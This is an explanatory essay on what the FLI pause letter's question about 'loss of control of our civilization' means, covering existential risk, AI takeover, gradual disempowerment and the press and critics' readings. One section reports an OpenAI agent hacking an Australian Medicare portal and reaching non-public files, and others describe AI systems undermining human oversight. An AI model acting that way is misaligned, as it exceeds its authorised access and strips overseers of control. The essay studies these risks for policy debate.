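# The AI pause letter's question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

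## The letter, its four questions and the words it uses

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The laboratories did not pause. The letter's second paragraph contains four questions, the last of which is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

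Many readers took that last question as proof that the pause letter was chiefly a warning about existential risk from AI, which is roughly the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. FLI's history and some of the works in the letter's footnotes give this existential-risk reading considerable support. But the body of the letter contains neither "existential" nor "extinction", and the passage around the question also covers several other subjects.

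### What FLI asked for

FLI began work in 2014. Its founders include the physicists Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. Its stated purpose is to steer new technologies away from "extreme large-scale risks".

The letter was a response to GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated the letter 22 March, but most people heard of it a week later. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out of control artificial intelligence race* (2023) gives the publication date as Wednesday 29 March. The letter had over 1,100 signatures that day, according to Fortune (2023). The gap between the dates probably has to do with an embargo. FLI had circulated the text privately, but somebody shared it on social media too early, and people added false names to the list before FLI was ready. The signature count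 reached 27,565 by early May, and FLI's web page now shows 31,810.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a fairly narrow demand, a halt to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which only a handful of companies could attempt. The halt had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. There was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, FLI suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in.

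During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The drafters also proposed measures for governments: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". Most of these measures would make sense even without considering existential risk.

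FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. What a given signatory believed is therefore weak evidence of what the drafters meant, though it is better evidence of what the letter's words could mean.

### The four questions

The letter says that existing AI systems are now becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and that "we must ask ourselves" four questions. The first is whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth. The second is whether to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The third is "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The fourth is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

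The questions differ in time scale. In 2023, people could expect propaganda and job losses from GPT-4 or its near successors, whereas the third question is about minds that did not yet exist and is hedged with "might eventually". The last question gives no date, doesn't mention machines, and doesn't explain how the loss would come about. A reader who has just read "replace us" will easily take it as a restatement of the third question, but the grammar also allows it to be read as the sum of all three earlier questions, including propaganda and unemployment.

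The next sentence is "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The word "such" refers to all four questions and presents them as choices that somebody is already making. This is a political complaint about who decides, and it would stand even if the companies' leaders decided well. It fits awkwardly with reading the paragraph as only about machines taking over, but it doesn't rule that reading out, since one can object both to risking humanity's future and to letting a few executives decide whether to risk it.

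The letter's standard is that companies should develop powerful AI only once "we" are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that this confidence must grow with the size of the possible effects. This puts the burden of proof on developers, and the burden is heaviest for systems that could do the most harm.

### What a search of the text turns up

The counts below come from FLI's May 2023 PDF of the letter, which includes the notes and a sample of prominent signatories.

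| Word | Body of the letter | Notes and works cited | List of signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| existential | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| x-risk | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| control | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The six in the last column are affiliations, mostly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The three in the notes are titles of papers: one on near-term AI as an existential risk factor, one on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and one on "X-risk analysis" for AI research. They share a footnote with nine other works, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, both about keeping control of very capable machines. The footnote also lists a paper on how language models may affect the labour market and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models whose authors soon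 protested against the letter. The letter cites all twelve works for one claim in its opening sentence, that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and has no footnote for its last question. The footnote shows that the drafters counted existential risk among those profound risks, but it doesn't show that they ranked it first.

The letter uses "catastrophic" when it says that society has paused "other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society". The word "other" places AI in the same group. The letter's examples are human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Of these, only gain-of-function research could obviously threaten the human species.

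Each time "control" appears in the body of the letter, it refers to control of something different. The laboratories are in an "out-of-control race", they are building digital minds that nobody can "reliably control", and the last question is about control of our civilization. The drafters did not explain how the first two lead to the third.

The drafters twice quoted a document that names existential risk, but both times they chose a sentence that does not mention it. This is harder to weigh than the other textual evidence. The first document is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference of AI researchers. The drafters quoted principle 20, on AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth", but not principle 21, on planning for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". The second is OpenAI's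 *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from which they took a sentence about independent review and limits on the growth of computing power. Elsewhere in that document, OpenAI promises to "operate as if these risks are existential".

The drafters may have left the word out on purpose, to avoid losing signatories, or they may just have chosen the sentences that helped their case. The second explanation seems sufficient for the OpenAI quotation, because that sentence comes close to endorsing a pause. It is less convincing for the Asilomar principles, where number 21 would have helped their case about as well as number 20.

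### Existential risk and two neighbouring terms

The importance of the missing word depends partly on what it means. The philosophers who developed the idea of "existential risk" meant something wider than the risk of extinction, though people often treat the two as synonyms.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He defined an existential risk as one that is both global and "terminal", where the bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Only one of his four classes of existential disaster consists of sudden extinction. Another covers futures in which an advanced civilization exists but realises only a small part of what was possible. His examples of this class include a superintelligence with faulty goals and a lasting, repressive world government.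 Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be horrible but would not qualify as an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He called an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and counted any risk of one as existential. His book, also called *The Precipice* (2020), distinguishes three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible state. A civilization that permanently lost control of its own course could meet either philosopher's definition with everybody still alive. The absence of the word "extinction" from the pause letter therefore does little by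 itself to show whether the risk it describes is existential.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task. The term appears once in the letter's body, as the topic of OpenAI's statement. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism and concern about existential risk often go together, but a person can have one without the other. The most obvious reason Ord gives for worrying about an existential catastrophe is that it would be terrible for the people alive when it struck.

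### The argument inside the last question

As a rhetorical question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" stands in for an argument. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. If laboratories go on training ever more powerful systems, there is a real risk that we lose control of our civilization.
2. That risk is not worth taking for what we would gain.
3. A pause would reduce the risk.
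4. So the laboratories should pause.

Let *p* be the probability of losing control if training continues and *q* the probability if it pauses. Let *L* be how bad the loss would be and *C* how bad the delay would be. On a simple weighing of benefits and drawbacks, the pause is worth having when (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*. The first premise is that *p* is large enough to worry about, and the third is that *q* is lower than *p*. The question mostly draws the reader's attention to *L*.

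In *AI as Symptom and Dream*, the science writer Margaret Wertheim wrote that the answer to all four questions is "tautologically" no, since no civilization wants to give up control of itself and nobody wants machines to "obsolete" us. She thought the question worth asking was whose interests the letter served. She noted that the Musk Foundation supplied 3.5 million of the roughly 4 million euros FLI received in 2021, and she suspected that researchers building AI wanted the public to see them as the only people able to make it safe.

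She is nearly right about the last question. Nobody wants to lose control of civilization, but the question is whether to *risk* it, and people routinely accept risks of things they don't want. OpenAI, for example, treated the risks of AGI as existential and still thought the benefits so great that stopping forever was neither possible nor desirable. A sane person could therefore answer "yes, if the chance is small enough." Her objection also fits the second question badly, because she herself argued that the phrase about "fulfilling" jobs contains an unstated judgement about which work deserves saving.

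FLI, though, asked for a pause of only six months. Very few people would accept an appreciable chance of losing control of civilization to avoid a delay that short, so the second premise is close to common ground, and Wertheim's "no" amounts to accepting it. Anyone who still rejects the conclusion has to deny the first premise, that the chance is appreciable, or the third, that a pause would lower it, both of which the question assumes.

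The third premise divides even people who accept the first. FLI argued for it on the grounds that a pause would provide time. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, published in FLI's newsletter, Akhil (2023) gave the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt", and the FAQs express the hope that companies would use the months to coordinate. Three years earlier, on FLI's podcast, Ord had been doubtful about slowing technology down at all. He said that if one country holds back, others may run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk, and he did not recommend that people worried about the long-term future spend their energy on slowing technology. He was talking about technological progress in general, though, and a halt to a few training runs is much smaller. FLI's answer to the worry about rivals was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That is a reasonable answer to that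 worry, but FLI also conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months, so a pause that short could lower *q* mainly by starting something that continued after it ended.

The first premise gets more support in the letter, from the footnoted research and the statement that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the new systems. FLI also acknowledged in the FAQs that it was assuming AGI was possible and coming sooner than many had expected, and that it might be wrong. Even if it was right, the argument is missing a step. A company can fail to control a program without anybody losing control of a civilization. To get from the first to the second, somebody has to explain what controlling a civilization means and who has that control now.

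## What losing control of a civilization could mean, and when it would be an existential risk

The phrase "loss of control of our civilization" omits most of what a reader would need to judge the risk. The noun "loss" leaves out who would lose control and who would gain it. "Our" suggests that people in general have control now, which is far from obvious. The phrase also leaves open whether people could later reverse the loss, which matters a lot because permanence is part of both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential risk.

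### Who or what would have control afterwards

The rest of the letter gives some support to each of three answers.

The most familiar meaning is that AI systems would take control. The letter's third question, about minds that might "replace us", suggests this reading. Anthony Aguirre of FLI later called this outcome "control inversion". According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys competing definitions, the term means that an AI comes to control its own controllers.

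Losing control could also mean that a few companies take it. The Future of Life Institute objects to leaving decisions about such risks to "unelected tech leaders", but this supports the reading less than it seems to, because the institute doesn't predict that the companies will end up ruling anybody. Still, if the public has no say in decisions this large, it has arguably lost some control already.

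Loss of control could also mean that nobody has control. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" describes an "out-of-control race". In such a race, each laboratory might prefer to slow down but not dare to because it expects its rivals to keep going, and the result could be one that nobody chose. The demand that a pause "include all key actors" fits this worry best, since a single laboratory that stopped would lose ground without ending the race.

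These answers are compatible, because companies in an AI race could gain power first and later lose it to their own AI systems. But they call for different remedies. Research on making AI obey its developers would help against an AI takeover, but it would do very little to stop a company from taking power with AI that already obeys it.

### Whether the last question repeats the third

If machines replaced us, we would no longer control our civilization. But people could also lose control to a company, or to nobody, without their numbers falling. The letter's last question is therefore wider than its third, which is about replacement. The drafters may still have meant it as a repetition, since people often write a strong closing line that adds nothing new.

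The letter's last question probably describes a consequence of the first three rather than a fourth item on the list, though this reading rests on one verb. The first three questions ask whether we should "let", "automate" and "develop", which are things people do on purpose. The last asks whether we should "risk" loss of control, which suggests that it would be a side effect of other choices.

This reading also doesn't explain how propaganda and unemployment would add up to a loss of control, since societies have had plenty of both without losing control of themselves. The remaining possibility is that the last question adds a separate danger, such as rule by companies. That seems unlikely, because the drafters would have introduced a new danger without saying what it was.

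### What it is to control a civilization

People who write about AI and loss of control have mostly skipped the question of what control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports finding no adequate basis for a common, clear definition, either in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply one, defining control as, roughly, the ability to set goals one could plausibly reach and then reach them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count, and neither do goals that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery.

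A person or group needs four things to be in control in this sense. They must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. And the parts of the group must work toward roughly the same goals as the whole.

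Humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and nobody designed its control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another. Some writers conclude that we never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues disagree, and their example of the ozone layer is persuasive. People discovered that certain chemicals were thinning the layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. Humanity set a goal and made progress towards it without anyone in charge. The most sensible view is therefore that people collectively have some control now and could come to have less.

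On this account, people can lose control without AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to large language models by late 2025, so one shared flaw could cause failures in many institutions at once. They also cite a 2023 experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they switched it off. This experiment is close to the letter's first question, which is about propaganda.

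A drawback of this definition is that it makes losing control ordinary. Chin and colleagues count missed trains and lost elections as examples. In that sense, we risk losing control every day and are right to. They deal with this by asking whose control is at stake, at what level, and whether the people concerned can recover. The letter's question is alarming only if the loss is at a very high level and hard to undo.

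### One agent and one website

An incident from June 2026 shows how far apart the levels can be. An OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

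This was a failure to control one system. Australians did not lose control of their health service, let alone their civilization. The delay is more worrying. ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The public learned of it only in late September. In Chin and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of sensing, since a government cannot correct what it doesn't know about. A three-month delay is tolerable for a statistics website, but much less so for a power grid.

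An incident like this could lead to the loss of a civilization only if a system were capable enough to defeat every attempt to correct it, or if a long series of changes left people unable to correct anything.

### A system that people cannot correct

The most widely reviewed account of the first route is in a series of reports that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, whom FLI had consulted on the pause letter, chairs the series. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control scenarios as ones in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a setting that gave them the opportunity.

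Some experts believe that losing control could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Others find this implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would detect the problem. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control of some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

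The *International AI Safety Report* has broadened its definition of loss of control. In the 2025 edition, the term meant that there was "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 definition also includes cases where the path is clear but ruinously expensive, so it now explicitly covers losses that people could reverse. The 2026 chapter, however, deals only with "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It leaves "passive" loss, in which people come to rely on AI too much, mostly to other parts of the report.

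Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet bring about such a scenario, partly because they could not work alone for long enough. They also noted that the length of task an AI agent can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this judgement goes out of date quickly.

### A civilization that stops needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the other route as "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization", which is very close to the letter's wording. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote the paper and also belong to the writing group for the 2026 safety report, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

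Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to function. They think this dependence matters more than we notice, because we have never seen these systems without it. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

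If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer depend on people to do it. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. Most income would no longer go to workers, so they would matter less as consumers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can afford to ignore their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, though it also still relies on heavy taxes from its citizens.

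One objection is that governments would tax the profits from AI and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who depend on the government for their income and no longer fund it through taxes have less influence over it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because AI development needs a functioning economy and functioning states. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, since in the milder version of their scenario the economy keeps growing and looks healthy by the usual measures.

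Their argument helps fill the gap in the pause letter. Propaganda affects culture, and automation affects the economy. If changes in either one weaken people's hold on the other and on the state, the developments in the letter's first two questions could together lead to the loss of control in its last. But the paper appeared almost two years after the letter, so while it shows that this reading makes sense, it isn't evidence that the drafters had it in mind.

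### Five cases

Whether a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe depends on the details, as the following cases show.

| Case | Who has control afterwards | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over permanently, and people survive | AI systems | Yes, unless the future is still a good one |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems, or nobody | Yes if people end up destitute, disputed if they stay comfortable |
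| A few firms rule for a long time | A small group of people | Only if nobody can ever remove them |
| A severe breakdown, followed by recovery | People, after an interval | No |
| Someone uses obedient AI to cause human extinction | Nobody is left | Yes |

The AI takeover could meet one of the two definitions of existential risk but not the other. Ord's definition is about humanity's potential, while Bostrom's is about "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. Chin and colleagues mention "AI successionists", who would accept digital successors to humanity. If those successors built something of great value, the takeover might not meet Bostrom's definition, however bad it was for us.

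People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose control but remain comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people keep their wealth, and perhaps grow richer, but decide almost nothing. They still count this as an enormous loss of human potential, since people could no longer direct resources towards ends of their own choosing. Someone who cares about how well people live, but not much about who is in charge, could reasonably disagree. There is much less room for disagreement about absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs.

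Rule by a few firms would have to be permanent to be an existential catastrophe, and permanence would be hard for any regime to achieve. Even a century of such rule would not qualify, for the same reason as Bostrom's ten-year empire. The best reason to think AI could make it permanent is again that a regime with automated forces would not need soldiers, or anyone else, to obey it. Such a regime might also detect a revolt before it started. In this case the AI would remain fully under the control of the wrong people.

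The severe breakdown would count as loss of control under the 2026 definition if AI systems had escaped control and recovery was extremely costly, but people's long-term potential would survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even when recovery is impossible, the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe, and it includes dystopias that last indefinitely among the possible outcomes. Ord, though, counts a permanent dystopia as existential.

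In the misuse case, a group might use AI to design a pathogen, with the AI following instructions throughout. This is an existential risk from AI without loss of control to AI. "Loss of control" is a strange way to describe extinction, and the letter's last question would be a poor warning of it. One could still say that an extinct species has lost control of its civilization, and Chin and colleagues list ceasing to exist among the ways to lose the ability to set goals.

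### Present-day AI as a risk factor

A disaster that people recover from can still increase existential risk by leaving them less able to cope with the next one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), one of the works in the letter's footnote, applies this idea to AI that already exists. It takes the term "existential risk factor" from Ord, for something that may not be an existential risk in itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which could lead to the use of much worse weapons.

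Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that AI can act as a risk factor by shifting power among states, companies and citizens, and by damaging the information people rely on. For instance, two countries that believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less on everything else and take fewer precautions. The paper deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it does not show that current AI raises existential risk on balance.

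Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, objected when FLI cited her research, which had argued that present-day AI could influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She added that some very important risks are not existential and get far less attention.

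If she is right, the letter's questions don't divide into present harms and existential risks, because a flood of propaganda could both do harm now and contribute to existential risk. But it would be a mistake to take this argument very far, because almost any serious social harm could count as a risk factor, and if that were enough, every complaint about AI would be a complaint about existential risk. "Loss of control of our civilization" seems instead to cover several kinds of existential catastrophe, along with some disasters from which people would recover.

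## How critics and the press read the question as a warning of existential risk

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, were among the first to put the existential-risk reading in writing. Their post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, sorted the pause letter's four questions under three headings. The questions about propaganda and jobs each had their own heading, and the last question shared the heading "Long-term existential risks" with the third, about nonhuman minds.

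Kapoor and Narayanan gave only a short reason for reading the question as a warning of existential risk. They wrote that people in AI had long discussed catastrophic long-term risks under the name of existential risk, or x-risk, and that the letter's warning about losing control over civilization reflected the same concern. They inferred this from the letter's wording and its resemblance to those earlier discussions. They did not mention FLI's donors, FLI's history or longtermism.

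### Three speculative harms and three real ones

Their main complaint was that FLI had each time picked a speculative version of a problem over the version that was already hurting people.

| Question in the letter | Speculative harm | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and untruth | Malicious disinformation campaigns | Misinformation from careless use of AI tools |
| Automating all the jobs | Language models make all jobs obsolete | AI tools exploit labour and shift power to companies |
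| Nonhuman minds, and loss of control of our civilization | Long-term existential risks | Near-term security risks |

On propaganda, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that disinformation is harder to spread than to write. They worried more about people trusting programs that produce plausible sentences rather than true ones. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they expected AI to move power from workers to a few companies. They cited artists whose work companies had used without paying them, and workers paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. On safety, they pointed out that users had already got chatbots to leak confidential details, and that hackers might take over personal assistants built on language models.

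They also thought a pause was the wrong approach. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, and a small one could already run on a laptop, so they favored regulating particular products instead. This is a good objection to containing language models in general, but it is weaker against FLI's proposal, which would have affected only the handful of companies able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4.

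Kapoor and Narayanan's critique only partly supports the existential-risk reading. They read the letter's last question as being about existential risk, but they treated that as one of the letter's three subjects and dismissed FLI's version of all three as speculative, so they didn't show that the letter was chiefly about existential risk. In discussing jobs, they also named the concentration of power in a few companies as a real harm that FLI had missed. "Loss of control of our civilization" could also mean rule by a few companies, and on that reading FLI and its critics were partly worried about the same thing.

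### Bender's thread and the statement on longtermism

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, went through the letter in a Twitter thread. She was glad that FLI had asked about propaganda and untruth, but called the questions that followed "unhinged #AIhype" that helped companies sell their products. Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan, she dismissed the question about jobs along with those about nonhuman minds and civilization.

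She objected mostly to the claims about what AI could do. In another tweet, quoted in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, she agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was about to. A few days later, an interviewer for Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023) asked her about the idea that AI could turn evil, take everyone's jobs and take over the world. She called such talk "a large distraction and a sales technique", because a company that might have built a world-ending monster would seem to have built something very impressive.

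On 31 March 2023, Bender and three of her co-authors published a joint reply (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that alarmism and hype overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter's hypothetical risks are the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Coldewey (2023) quoted that phrase near the top of the TechCrunch story *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*.

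The critics based part of their case on the letter's wording. They quoted "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence", and objected to the choice between a "flourishing" future and a "potentially catastrophic" one. They based the rest on what they knew, or believed, about FLI rather than on anything in the letter. They described FLI as a longtermist organisation broadly committed to a future in which people become enhanced posthumans, colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

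Gebru and colleagues did not quote the letter's last question, but they quoted and agreed with the next sentence, which says that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. They added that academics with close financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make them either, and that the decisions should involve the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work companies had taken.

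They accused FLI of addressing none of the harms that AI was already causing. The accusation is right about the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, which the letter doesn't mention. It is too strong about synthetic media, because the letter called for watermarks, a remedy they had just praised. The third harm on their list was the concentration of power in a few hands, which FLI's sentence about tech leaders at least touches on.

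Other writers went further, linking the letter to longtermism. Axbom's *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic* says the last question expresses the drafters' "biggest concern" and explains that concern by their longtermism. The letter doesn't rank its questions, though a reader may fairly take the last one as the most emphasized. Popular Science based the link to longtermism mainly on who supported FLI. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* based it on the words "powerful digital minds", and described longtermism as a belief that AI poses long-term or existential risks to humanity's future. That description equates longtermism with worry about existential risk.

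The argument from longtermism is also partly circular. If FLI's leaders are longtermists, they probably care a great deal about existential risk, which makes it more likely that the ambiguous phrase refers to it. But the critics used FLI's reputation to interpret the letter and then treated the letter as another example of FLI's ideology, which adds no evidence for their interpretation.

### What reporters did with the phrase

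Some reporters centred their stories on "loss of control". Ars Technica's headline was *Fearing “loss of control,” AI critics call for 6-month pause in AI development* (2023). The headline omits "of our civilization", so a reader could take it to mean control of the AI systems themselves, which the letter also discusses. Ars Technica called the letter's four questions "loaded" and said that some of them assumed hypothetical scenarios that many in AI disputed, such as the loss of all jobs and the loss of control of civilization. It then reported that FLI's founders were concerned about existential risks and that AI had been a key focus for the group.

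Coldewey, the TechCrunch reporter, wrote that FLI wanted the pause to avoid "loss of control of our civilization", among other threats, but named no other threat in that sentence. Later in the article, Coldewey dismissed worry about a *Terminator*-style robot apocalypse as a red herring.

Marketplace combined the third question with the last, writing that nonhuman minds might eventually outsmart us, "risking" the loss of control. This wording makes the loss of control a consequence of nonhuman minds, a link the letter doesn't make. The Butler Eagle's *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for halt in 'dangerous race'* quoted the questions about propaganda, nonhuman minds and civilization but left out the one about jobs, so two of the three questions it quoted were about the far future.

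Other reports began with nearer harms. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* started with automated jobs and misinformation, then mentioned "the distant prospect" of AI systems that could replace humans and remake civilization. GBH also put disinformation and jobs before "more catastrophic future risks out of the realms of science fiction". BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* opened with "fears of a threat to humanity", but its summary of the letter began with misinformation and jobs, introduced the question about nonhuman minds with "more speculatively", and didn't quote the question about loss of control. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) opened with "potential risks to society and humanity", a phrase that could cover either nearer harms or existential risk.

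These English-language reports are too few to show which approach was more common, but they suggest that the phrase was not enough by itself to convey existential risk. Reporters who wanted readers to see it as a warning of that risk added a cause, a film reference or a paragraph about FLI. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) is the clearest case. It quoted FLI's mission statement and said that the letter's argument "roughly represents" the position of longtermist critics such as Musk. It explained this position as the fear of an AI with both the power to destroy humanity and the goal of doing so, a goal the letter's drafters did not mention.

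### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a single 22-word sentence. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and grouped that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Many readers had already found the same warning in the pause letter.

The pause letter contains a demand, a deadline and a list of policies, but its body does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The May statement names extinction but contains no specific demand. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that this probably helped attract the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", signed the May statement, as did Demis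 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Musk and Wozniak signed only the pause letter, while Bengio and Russell signed both.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that people lose the main message of a longer statement and object to small details. The introduction to the center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives another reason for a short statement, that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. If the pause letter had already voiced that concern plainly, there would have been less need for a second document. This is only weak evidence about what FLI meant, because the letter's demand for a pause also gave people a good reason to want something else to sign.

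Two open letters on AI risk appeared in the spring of 2023, and most accounts that mention the extinction sentence have been careful not to attribute it to the wrong one. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day of the statement, described the two documents separately. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, cites each under its own name. *Extinction of the human species* comes closest to confusing them. It quotes the sentence from "an open letter signed by many leading technologists in 2023", which describes the pause letter just as well, but it doesn't name the pause letter.

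By 2025, critics had much more explicit predictions of human extinction to dispute. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenged "AI 2027", a scenario about the near future of AI, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Meyer wrote that the one-sentence statement in May kept one of the most criticised features of the pause letter, its focus on possible long-term risks rather than on propaganda and bias. This criticism is a little unfair to the pause letter, whose first question is about propaganda.

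### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

The critics also argued that talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that such worries had "sucked up the oxygen". In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them. Alex Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft as harms that deserved attention instead.

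Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the argument precisely. Risto Uuk works for FLI, so they are not neutral, but they wrote out the steps more fully than the critics had:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives come to dominate debates on policy, where they argue for self-regulation. Companies steer public discussion towards future risks. Politicians concentrate on laws for future AI.
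2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

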